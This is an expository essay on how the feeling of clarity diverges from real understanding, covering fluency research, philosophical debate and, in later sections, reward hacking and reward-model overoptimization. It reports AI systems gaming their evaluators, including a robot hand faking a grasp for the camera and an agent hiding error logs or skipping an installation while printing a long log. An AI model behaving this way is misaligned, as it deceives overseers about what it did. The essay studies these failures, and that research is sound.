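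Prior belief also affects how people rate an explanation. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, showed 150 people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scanning study of violent offenders. Half read that the scans supported the death penalty as a deterrent to crime, and half read that they did not. Supporters of the death penalty rated the neuroscience higher when the scans supported deterrence, and opponents rated it higher when they did not. A second experiment, on abortion, showed the same pattern.

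These experiments show a limit to the allure effect but don't explain it. Every article contained neuroscience, so the experiments can't show whether neuroscience persuaded either side more than other evidence would have. And irrelevant science still raised ratings of explanations about the curse of knowledge and lizards, topics on which few people have strong opinions. More likely, people accept an impressive reference when they have no reason to resist the conclusion.

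Kimmo Eriksson's 2012 study of meaningless mathematics suggests that the effect isn't limited to neuroscience, or to people without much education. He asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. One of the two, chosen at random, included an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract higher because of it, while people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Trust in expertise that people couldn't check explains this better than a liking for lower-level sciences, since a meaningless equation doesn't describe smaller parts of anything.

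### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or thinking about something. People use it as a cue to truth and understanding, often without noticing. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were either easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about the rate of chance. Reber and Schwarz proposed that people notice the ease but not its source, and treat it as a sign that the statement is true.

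Repetition also makes statements seem truer, probably in part because a repeated statement is easier to process. Psychologists have replicated that effect many times, but the effect of print color has been less reliable. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported in 2008 that it appeared only when a statement was easier or harder to read than the one before it. Vogel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that visual ease affects judgments of beauty more than judgments of truth, which depend more on how easy the meaning is to grasp.

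Daniel Oppenheimer extended the idea to writing in a 2006 paper on needlessly long words. He replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants as the vocabulary got more complicated. Readers also judged an author more intelligent when Oppenheimer simplified the vocabulary of a dissertation abstract, and when they read the simpler of two translations of a passage from Descartes. A font that was hard to read lowered the author's apparent intelligence. But when a page was faint because the printer was low on toner, readers could see that the author was not to blame, so they overcorrected and judged the author more intelligent.

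Oppenheimer's samples were small groups of students, so the direction of his results is more trustworthy than the size of the effects. In a 2019 study of about 650 people, Bullock and colleagues similarly found that jargon made texts about new technologies harder to process and readers more resistant to them.

In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,000 people in 2015 and found no benefit. Making a text harder to read therefore isn't a reliable way to make people think more carefully about it.

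### Plain words and impressive references

The two lines of research seem to conflict. If people prefer text that is easy to process, irrelevant neuroscience should make an explanation less appealing.

Separating technical words from references to science resolves most of the conflict. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues compared neuroscience explanations that used technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" with ones that used plain phrases such as "brain scans". People preferred both to explanations without neuroscience, and the jargon made no further difference. So the appeal came from mentioning the brain, which a writer can do in simple words.

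The studies also differ in how much difficulty they add. Oppenheimer changed words throughout a text, so readers kept running into them. Weisberg and colleagues added a sentence or so to a short, readable paragraph. Eriksson's equation is harder to follow, but a reader can skip it, understand the rest of the abstract, and still think the work involved mathematics.

The experiments also measured different things. Oppenheimer's readers judged how intelligent an author was, while Weisberg's judged how satisfying an explanation was. Someone can think a writer pretentious and still find an explanation satisfying because it mentions the frontal lobe.

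If this is right, a bad explanation should be most appealing when it is easy to understand and refers to something impressive, and filling it with jargon should make it less appealing. The 2015 experiment supports only part of this prediction, because even its most technical explanations were short.

### Length, causes and labels

In the 2015 experiments, padding raised ratings even when it contained no neuroscience. The psychologist Eve Kikas had already found that people prefer longer explanations. That preference is partly reasonable, because longer explanations usually contain more information, but a reader who doesn't know the subject may have trouble telling information from padding.

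Zemla, Sloman and colleagues found that readers also preferred everyday explanations that named more causal mechanisms, and that simplicity did not predict which ones they thought were good. Many of the explanations came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to complicated questions. The researchers suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. A list of causes can give that impression even if several of them contributed little.

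A label can make an explanation more satisfying even when it adds no information. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo gave people explanations of someone's behavior that appealed to a tendency or condition. The explanations were the same except that some gave the condition a name, and people found those more satisfying. A further experiment suggested that people took the name as a sign that the condition had an underlying cause, and that this cause produced the behavior. That is often a reasonable guess, since doctors do name diseases once they know the cause, but they also name conditions that they can't yet explain.

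Even a reason that adds no information can persuade people when little is at stake. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the experimenter had five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a copier could say, 93% agreed, about as many as when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. The experiment measured whether people agreed to a request, so it is only indirect evidence of how they judge explanations.

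## Is the feeling of clarity a reliable sign of understanding?

The feeling that something is clear often accompanies understanding, but people can also have it without understanding, and the two cases feel much the same. Psychologists have measured the gap between the feeling and actual understanding, and philosophers have argued about what follows from it. C. Thi Nguyen thinks people use the feeling to decide when to stop thinking, which makes it useful to anyone who wants them to stop early. J. D. Trout argued that the feeling is not evidence that an explanation is good. Henk de Regt replied that scientists need theories they find intelligible, and that intelligibility is more than a feeling.

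### Knowing when to stop

Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, uses "clarity" to mean the feeling associated with understanding, whether or not the person does understand. His argument goes like this:

1. People face more questions than they have time to investigate, so they have to leave most of them unfinished.
2. They therefore need a quick way to judge that they have thought about something enough, and they often use the feeling of clarity. When they feel confused they keep going, and when things feel clear they move on.
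3. The feeling can occur without understanding.
4. So anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

The claim that people stop inquiring when things feel clear has the least evidence behind it. Nguyen calls it a supposition. He supports it mainly by how much it would explain, from the appeal of conspiracy theories to institutions' attachment to simple metrics, and he says it needs more empirical study. The closest experiments, on processing fluency, measured whether people believed a statement, not whether they stopped looking for evidence.

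In a later talk, *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen adds that it doesn't much matter whether he has identified the right signal, because people with limited time need some signal for when to stop inquiring, and someone can exploit whichever one they use. His general point about mental shortcuts therefore doesn't depend on clarity being the right signal, but this leaves open whether clarity is the shortcut to worry about.

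Nguyen doesn't think people are foolish to rely on the feeling. He cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who showed mathematically that fluency is a good cue to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. Similar reasoning applies to clarity. Suppose a reader understands half of the explanations she reads. She finds 90% of those clear, and 30% of the others. Out of 100 explanations, 60 will feel clear, and she will understand 45 of those, or 75%. Now suppose writers learn to make explanations feel clear to people who don't understand them, so that the 30% rises to 80%. Then 85 will feel clear, and she will still understand only 45 of those, or 53%. That is barely above the 50% she understands overall, so the feeling is now almost useless as a sign of understanding.

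### How to fake clarity

To work out how someone could fake clarity, Nguyen asks what real understanding is like. When people come to understand something, they enjoy the sudden fitting together of scattered facts. Afterwards they can quickly sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others. Nguyen calls this ease cognitive facility. A manipulator can imitate it by offering a system of simple categories that connect neatly and apply to everything, which makes explaining things easy.

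A manipulator has two advantages over an honest teacher. The manipulator's system only has to hold up until people stop examining it, and because it doesn't have to be accurate, the manipulator can change anything that makes it less appealing. Nguyen says he adapted this argument from his mother. When he begged for fast food as a child, she told him that of course it tasted better than her cooking, because its makers didn't have to make it nutritious.

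One of his case studies is a university where he once worked. Departments had to show the quality of their teaching in numbers, using an official list of learning outcomes. If students did well on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking, the scores counted as evidence that the class taught critical thinking, writing, moral reflection and mathematical reasoning. A database then passed the results up to the department, the college and the university, where they counted as evidence for "core values" such as community and engagement. A professor could trace every link in this chain and justify a course in terms that administrators would accept at once. But the multiple-choice test was weak evidence that students had become better at moral reflection.

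This system exists because large institutions need figures they can compare and add up, not because anyone meant to deceive. Nguyen thinks such a system can still exploit people's reliance on clarity. It also gives its users some real abilities, because a professor who knows the system can quickly produce justifications that colleagues understand. Any test of understanding therefore has to check people's answers against something outside the system.

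### Trout's case against the feeling

*Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) begins with false explanations that satisfied the people who believed them. The ancient physician Galen attributed melancholy to an excess of black bile. The astronomer Ptolemy argued that the changing length of the day would make no sense unless the Earth was at the center of the universe. Trout admits that Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation, so the feeling can accompany true explanations too.

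He then argues that the feeling comes partly from two biases that have little to do with truth. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84% showed the bias. Scientists usually explain an outcome after they know it, so it can seem inevitable to them.

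The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give odds that their answers were right. At odds of 100 to 1, people were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right about 99% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

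Trout suggests that the settled feeling produced by overconfidence may make people stop looking for other explanations, and Nguyen later makes a similar claim. Trout wants scientists to judge explanations by their accuracy and pay little attention to the feeling. Nguyen thinks this is reasonable advice for a scientific community that can test its ideas over generations, but not for someone who has to decide how to vote.

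Trout's evidence shows that the feeling is a poor guide, but not that it is useless. In the study of causes of death, people were much too confident, but they were right more often when they gave longer odds, so their confidence contained some information. The historical examples don't show how reliable the feeling is, because nobody has counted how often it accompanied true explanations and how often false ones.

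### Intelligibility as a skill

In *Discussion note*, de Regt (2004) read Trout as dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to knowledge, and defended a pragmatic account on which understanding matters. As he later summarized it in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, scientists understand phenomena by basing their explanations on intelligible theories, and a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. For example, someone who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can predict without calculating that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. The host of the podcast Brain Inspired uses the same kind of test to explain de Regt's account, and distinguishes it from "that feeling of something clicking in your mind".

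On this account, explanation requires intelligibility. Scientists can't explain anything with a theory, even an accurate one, if none of them can apply it. Intelligibility depends on the user, so the same equations may be intelligible to a specialist but not to a physicist from another field.

In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout replied that de Regt had missed his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. That seems right about the feeling of understanding. Trout had objected to treating the feeling as evidence, which de Regt doesn't defend either. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places both philosophers among those who identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

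Their real disagreement is about truth. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, says that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it behaves, and that the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. On this view, scientists can gain understanding from simplified or fictional models, as they often do. But it also seems to mean that astronomers who used Ptolemy's theory to predict the planets' positions had some understanding of the planets, which Trout would call counterfeit.

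### When an AI system has the skill

De Regt's account raises a problem for scientists who rely on AI, since a system can give them good predictions without giving them the skill to make any themselves. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that such scientists are prone to three illusions:

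- Explanatory depth: scientists fall for the same illusion as people asked about zippers, in this case because an AI tool can model or predict a phenomenon.
- Exploratory breadth: scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. A psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model, for instance, may drift toward questions that people can answer in writing.
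- Objectivity: scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett made an argument and didn't run an experiment, so their paper doesn't show how common these illusions are. Tests of understanding would also miss some of them, because a scientist might understand every result and still not notice that a whole class of questions had disappeared from the field.

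### Do all scientists have illusions of understanding?

Shiffrin and colleagues argue in their 2026 essay that the problem doesn't depend on AI or on difficult subjects. Their main example is linear regression, fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand. In 1967 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a school where the average weights of boys and of girls stay the same all year. One statistician concludes that nothing happened to either group. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight, finds that the boys tend to end up heavier, and concludes that boys gained more. But those boys were light for boys and those girls were heavy for girls, so regression to the mean would tend to move them toward the average for their own sex. Lord thought it absurd to conclude that boys gained more, yet respected statisticians have found reasons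 to defend that conclusion ever since. Shiffrin and colleagues make a mistake here themselves, writing in one sentence that the boy's predicted weight goes down and the girl's goes up, which is backwards.

They also claim that scientists tend to stop searching after finding a plausible cause or a model that predicts well. This applies Nguyen's claim about clarity to scientists, but they cite no study that measured when scientists stop.

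In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Daniel Heck (2026), a psychologist at the University of Marburg, objects to calling an understanding an illusion just because it is incomplete. Every explanation leaves something out, he argues, so by that standard every scientist always has an illusion. He would keep the word for cases such as when scientists ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realize how narrowly it applies. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never establish that a theory is true but can find out that it is wrong.

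Heck recommends formal models and preregistration for exposing the worst illusions. A formal model states a theory in equations, which brings out hidden assumptions and yields predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. Preregistration means writing down hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data, so scientists can't later persuade themselves that they expected the result. This directly counters the hindsight bias that worried Trout.

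Heck agrees with Shiffrin and colleagues that a model can predict well without explaining, so he says scientists must also test it in new situations. He admits that one failed test can't show whether the theory or a side assumption was wrong, and that no single tool guarantees a deep explanation. His tools check whether an explanation holds up, regardless of how the scientist feels about it.

### Is the feeling easier to fake than the ability?

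Nguyen's argument holds only if the feeling of clarity is easier to produce than the ability that should go with it. If writers could produce that feeling only by helping readers understand, nobody could gain much by faking clarity.

Some experiments suggest that a feeling of clarity is easier to produce than understanding. Rhodes and colleagues raised readers' ratings of their own understanding just by adding irrelevant neuroscience, which is much less work than teaching people to find the flaw in a study. But most such effects are smaller, and the experimenters usually didn't measure whether people stopped looking for information sooner.

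A direct experiment would give two teams of writers the same explanation and the same time to improve it. One team would try to raise readers' ratings of clarity, and the other would try to raise readers' scores on a test the writers had not seen. New readers would then get one version at random, rate its clarity, have the chance to read further sources, and take the test. If Nguyen is right, the version written for ratings would gain a lot in rated clarity and little in test scores, and its readers would open fewer further sources. If test scores rose along with the ratings, it would seem hard to make readers feel they understand without helping them understand. If only the ratings rose but readers kept looking at further sources, Nguyen would be wrong that the feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring.

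The test would need to ask readers for answers that can turn out to be wrong, such as predictions. Asking them to explain events wouldn't be enough, because a conspiracy theorist can explain almost any event, and could have explained the opposite just as easily.

The results would probably also depend on the subject. Nguyen notes that engineers find out when their theory of bridge-building is wrong because bridges fall down, while mistakes about morality or social problems have no such obvious consequences. People who get quick feedback can learn to distrust a misleading feeling of clarity, so faked clarity should last longest where feedback is slow. An experiment that only tested people on bridge-building could therefore overstate how reliable the feeling is.

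Nguyen recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, much as people learn to be wary of food that is a little too delicious. That suspicion may prompt someone to check a claim they would otherwise have accepted, but it can't show whether the claim is false, because true ideas such as natural selection can also be satisfying.

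## Why does selecting for apparent clarity widen the gap?

Choosing artifacts by how clear they seem favors any feature that makes them seem clear, including features that don't help anyone understand them. The harm depends largely on whether producers can respond to the ratings. Someone who picks the best-rated of several existing explanations usually gets one that people understand better than average, though by less than its rating suggests. When producers can adjust their work to the ratings, understanding can fall while ratings rise. A toy model with invented numbers shows both effects, and computer scientists have proved related results and run experiments on AI systems.

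### Choosing from a pile

Suppose an artifact's rating is $r = u + p$, where $u$ is actual understanding and $p$ is polish, meaning everything else that raises ratings, such as smooth prose and impressive references. Across artifacts, $u$ and $p$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Understanding has a variance of 1 and polish a variance of 4, so polish has twice the standard deviation.

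Understanding then accounts for one fifth of the variance in ratings. On average, it also makes up one fifth of any particular rating:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(p)}\, r = \frac{r}{5}$$

Picking the artifact with the highest rating gives these averages:

| Artifacts to choose from | Winner's rating | Understanding | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
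| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Choosing the top-rated artifact from a larger pool improves understanding, but the gap between rating and understanding, which in this model is just the polish, grows four times as fast. Choosing by a direct test of understanding would give an understanding score of 1.54 from ten artifacts and 3.24 from a thousand, so choosing by ratings gets less than half of what is available. The top-rated of ten artifacts is worse than average for understanding about 23% of the time, compared with less than 6% for the top-rated of a thousand.

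*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the one-fifth rule in general form, for a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. The proof assumes that the true value follows a bell curve and that the noise either does too or stays within a narrow range. If polish occasionally took values far more extreme than a bell curve allows, the highest ratings would come almost entirely from polish, and choosing from a larger pool would eventually bring understanding back toward average.

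The choice of variances matters too. In the 2015 experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, the quality of an explanation affected ratings more than irrelevant neuroscience did, so polish may have less effect in practice than it does here.

### Changing what gets made

Suppose a producer has ten units of effort to divide. Each unit spent on understanding raises both understanding and the rating by 1, while each unit spent on polish raises the rating by 2 and leaves understanding unchanged. A producer who splits the effort evenly gets a rating of 15 and an understanding of 5. Moving one unit from understanding to polish raises the rating by 1 and lowers understanding by 1, so a producer who wants the highest rating puts all ten units into polish and gets a rating of 20 and an understanding of zero.

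This is much more dangerous than choosing from a pile, where a higher rating is still evidence of more understanding. Here a higher rating means less understanding, and since ratings go up in both situations, someone who sees only the ratings can't tell which one they are in.

Comparing ratings with test scores beforehand may not help. Suppose all producers initially split their effort evenly, but some work harder than others. One who puts in six units gets a rating of 9 and an understanding of 3, and one who puts in ten gets 15 and 5. Understanding is always exactly a third of the rating, so a researcher would conclude that ratings are a perfect proxy, but that relationship disappears once producers start working for ratings.

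The producer doesn't have to intend this. A training algorithm that adjusts a model toward whatever scored higher would widen the gap too, and so would writers who copy whichever explanations sell best.

Understanding falls to zero only because each unit of polish adds as much to the rating as the one before. In reality, the tenth hour of polishing probably adds less than the first. If the rating were $\sqrt{e_u} + 2\sqrt{e_p}$, where $e_u$ and $e_p$ are the effort spent on understanding and polish, the highest-rated split of ten units would be two for understanding and eight for polish.

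### When ratings and understanding stay together

Some polish helps people understand. Shorter sentences or a good diagram may raise the rating because they help readers follow the argument. If each unit of polish also added half a unit of understanding, a producer who put everything into polish would leave readers with 5 units of understanding instead of 0. If it added a full unit, no understanding would be lost. Irrelevant neuroscience, by contrast, can raise ratings without adding understanding.

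Evaluators may also be able to check their impressions and learn to discount polish. Suppose polish has a quarter of its former effect on ratings. The variance it contributes drops from 4 to 0.25, and understanding accounts for four fifths of the variance in ratings. The highest-rated of ten artifacts then gets, on average, 1.38 points from understanding and 0.34 from polish, and the highest-rated of a thousand gets 2.90 and 0.72.

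The same discount has a more drastic effect on a producer who divides effort between polish and understanding. Polish now earns half a point per unit instead of 2, while understanding still earns one, so all ten units go to understanding. If evaluators had discounted polish only to 1.2 points, the producer would not have shifted any effort. Better checking can therefore seem useless for a long time and then work suddenly, once polish earns less per unit than understanding. With diminishing returns, the change would be gradual.

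### When can someone game a proxy?

The toy model has only two ingredients. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked more generally when it is safe to optimize an imperfect proxy. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. A proxy $J_1$ and a true reward $J_2$ are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

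$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable because, although the robot may neglect the kitchen, no change that raises its reward makes the house worse. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the pair is hackable because the robot earns more reward by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both other rooms.

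Skalse and colleagues prove that safe proxies like the first one almost never exist when a system can adjust its behavior by small amounts in any direction. In that case, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward corresponds to an arrow pointing toward higher reward. Unless the two arrows point the same way, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The result holds even among policies that are all nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, an imperfect but safe proxy always exists, provided that the policies don't all behave the same way.

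The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also uses a strict definition, which counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach any of the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

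The theorem implies that unless clarity ratings match understanding exactly, some change probably raises the rating and lowers understanding. It doesn't show how likely training is to find that change. Choosing from a set of artifacts is also hackable by this definition, because the set contains pairs in which the better-rated artifact is understood less well.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that separates the two situations in the toy model. The definition starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy, and concerns what happens after optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition for hacking as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, meaning that the best policy under the proxy $\tilde r$ earns less true reward $r$ than the policy it started from.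 By this definition, choosing the best of ten from a pile is not hacking, because average understanding rises from 0 to 0.69, but the producers who began by splitting ten units evenly are hacking, because understanding falls from 5 to 0.

### How quickly over-optimization sets in

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as developers optimize harder against a reward model, which stands in for human raters during training. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses the proxy to pick the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, while reinforcement learning changes the language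 model itself.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d$, a measure of how far the answers had moved from those of the original model (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ). These formulas fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

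The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

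The one-fifth rule can't explain why the true value falls, since in that model it always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike anything the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself and keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen models produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

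Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger of two language models did not over-optimize more than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Some newer methods train models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimize, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them when GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

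Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is how far the developers let the model move (here the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, pushing further can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every question, doubling the limit that applies with a thousand comparisons would take about eight trillion.

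They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data clearly show diminishing returns but don't settle the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons.

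### The robot hand

In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out cases where human raters prefer something that only appears to be what they wanted, giving a robot hand as an example.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and a system learned from their choices what to aim for. This worked well on some tasks. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. But a robot hand that was supposed to pick up a ball learned instead to put itself between the camera and the ball, so that it looked to the people watching as if the hand was holding the ball.

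A better reward model would not have helped, because this one had correctly learned what evaluators approved of, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed it. Getting between the camera and the ball was also presumably easier than grasping, so the hand was like the producer who gains more approval per unit of effort from polish than from substance. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and the fake grasp no longer won their approval.

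### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of failure. In its model, the evaluator sees only some observations of what happened, such as a log file or a camera view. The evaluator uses these to form a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the option that seems better given that belief. RLHF normally assumes that evaluators see everything. If they don't, RLHF with unlimited data produces whichever behavior looks best to them.

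Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the behavior that is actually best:

- Deceptive inflation: the system looks better to evaluators, and they overestimate it by more on average.
- Overjustification: evaluators underestimate the system by less, but its actual performance is worse.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if no behavior is both the best and the best-looking, RLHF leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that evaluators don't know how the system tends to behave. An evaluator who knew that exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no systematic error, even without seeing anything.

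One example is an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer while the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator tends to assume an empty log means nothing went wrong, the agent learns to hide failures.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves an empty log by default, but the agent can produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. When a simulated evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent installed the software and printed the long log. Lang and colleagues compare printing the long log to a PhD student spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

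Someone reading an explanation can see the text, but not whether it is true or whether they could use it next week. An explainer working for their approval might leave out a complication that would have raised doubts, which is inflation. It might also add pages of citations to look thorough, which is overjustification if the extra pages burden readers more than they help. Journal reviewers have a similar problem because they rarely see the experiments behind a paper. So do people with little time to check, even when everything is in front of them, as Wen and colleagues found with models trained on human approval.

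In principle, a training method could correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations, giving the method an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best behavior in three of four settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, while standard RLHF found it in none. In practice, nobody knows evaluators' beliefs that precisely, and even perfect knowledge may not be enough. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so we can't infer from the evaluator's choices how much they would mind the suppression.

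### Systems that keep producing new artifacts

An open-ended system repeats the selection many times, because it keeps producing artifacts and often builds new ones out of old ones. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, its artifacts must be learnable, so that seeing more of them reduces $\ell(t,T)$, the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ from those up to time $t$. They must also be novel, so that something harder to predict always comes later:

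$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two conditions, novelty and learnability, with a television showing random static. Viewers can learn the pattern of the static, but after that they see nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to random, unrelated channels, viewers keep seeing new things, but the channels seen so far don't help them predict the next one. The Go program AlphaGo meets both conditions. It kept finding strategies that beat the best human players, and people who studied its play won more often against it, which they couldn't have done merely by feeling that they understood Go better.

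Suppose the system instead measured learnability by asking observers how much they had learned from each artifact. The randomly switching television could then pass. If a narrator gave a fluent reason for every change of channel, viewers might feel they were working out the pattern while predicting the next channel no better than before. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could make almost anything count as open-ended. A feeling of having learned doesn't meet that requirement, because the artifact can change the feeling.

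Ratings would also hide the point where artifacts become too difficult. Measured prediction error stops falling at that point, and the system no longer counts as learnable. Ratings might not reflect this, since readers can miss a contradiction and still rate their understanding highly.

In a repeated version of the toy model, a system makes ten variants of an artifact, each changing understanding and polish by random amounts with the same variances as before, and the best-rated variant becomes the starting point for the next round. After ten rounds, understanding has risen by 6.9 on average and polish by 27.5. Rating a hundred variants of the original in a single batch and taking the best would raise them by 1.1 and 4.5. Repeated selection therefore produces more understanding, but also a far larger gap. This assumes that there is always room to improve. If understanding reaches its limit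 before polish does, later rounds add only polish, and if variants have to trade understanding for polish, understanding falls with each round.

### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Researchers have already let language models do some of the choosing. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained AI agents in simulated worlds, including a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent there could practice an enormous number of tasks, but many of those it could learn, such as collecting slightly more wood than last time, would teach it nothing useful.

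OMNI is more likely to select tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed more, a measure called learning progress. It also uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the chance of selecting a boring task by 0.001. In the Minecraft-like game, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents trained on random tasks or on learning progress alone.

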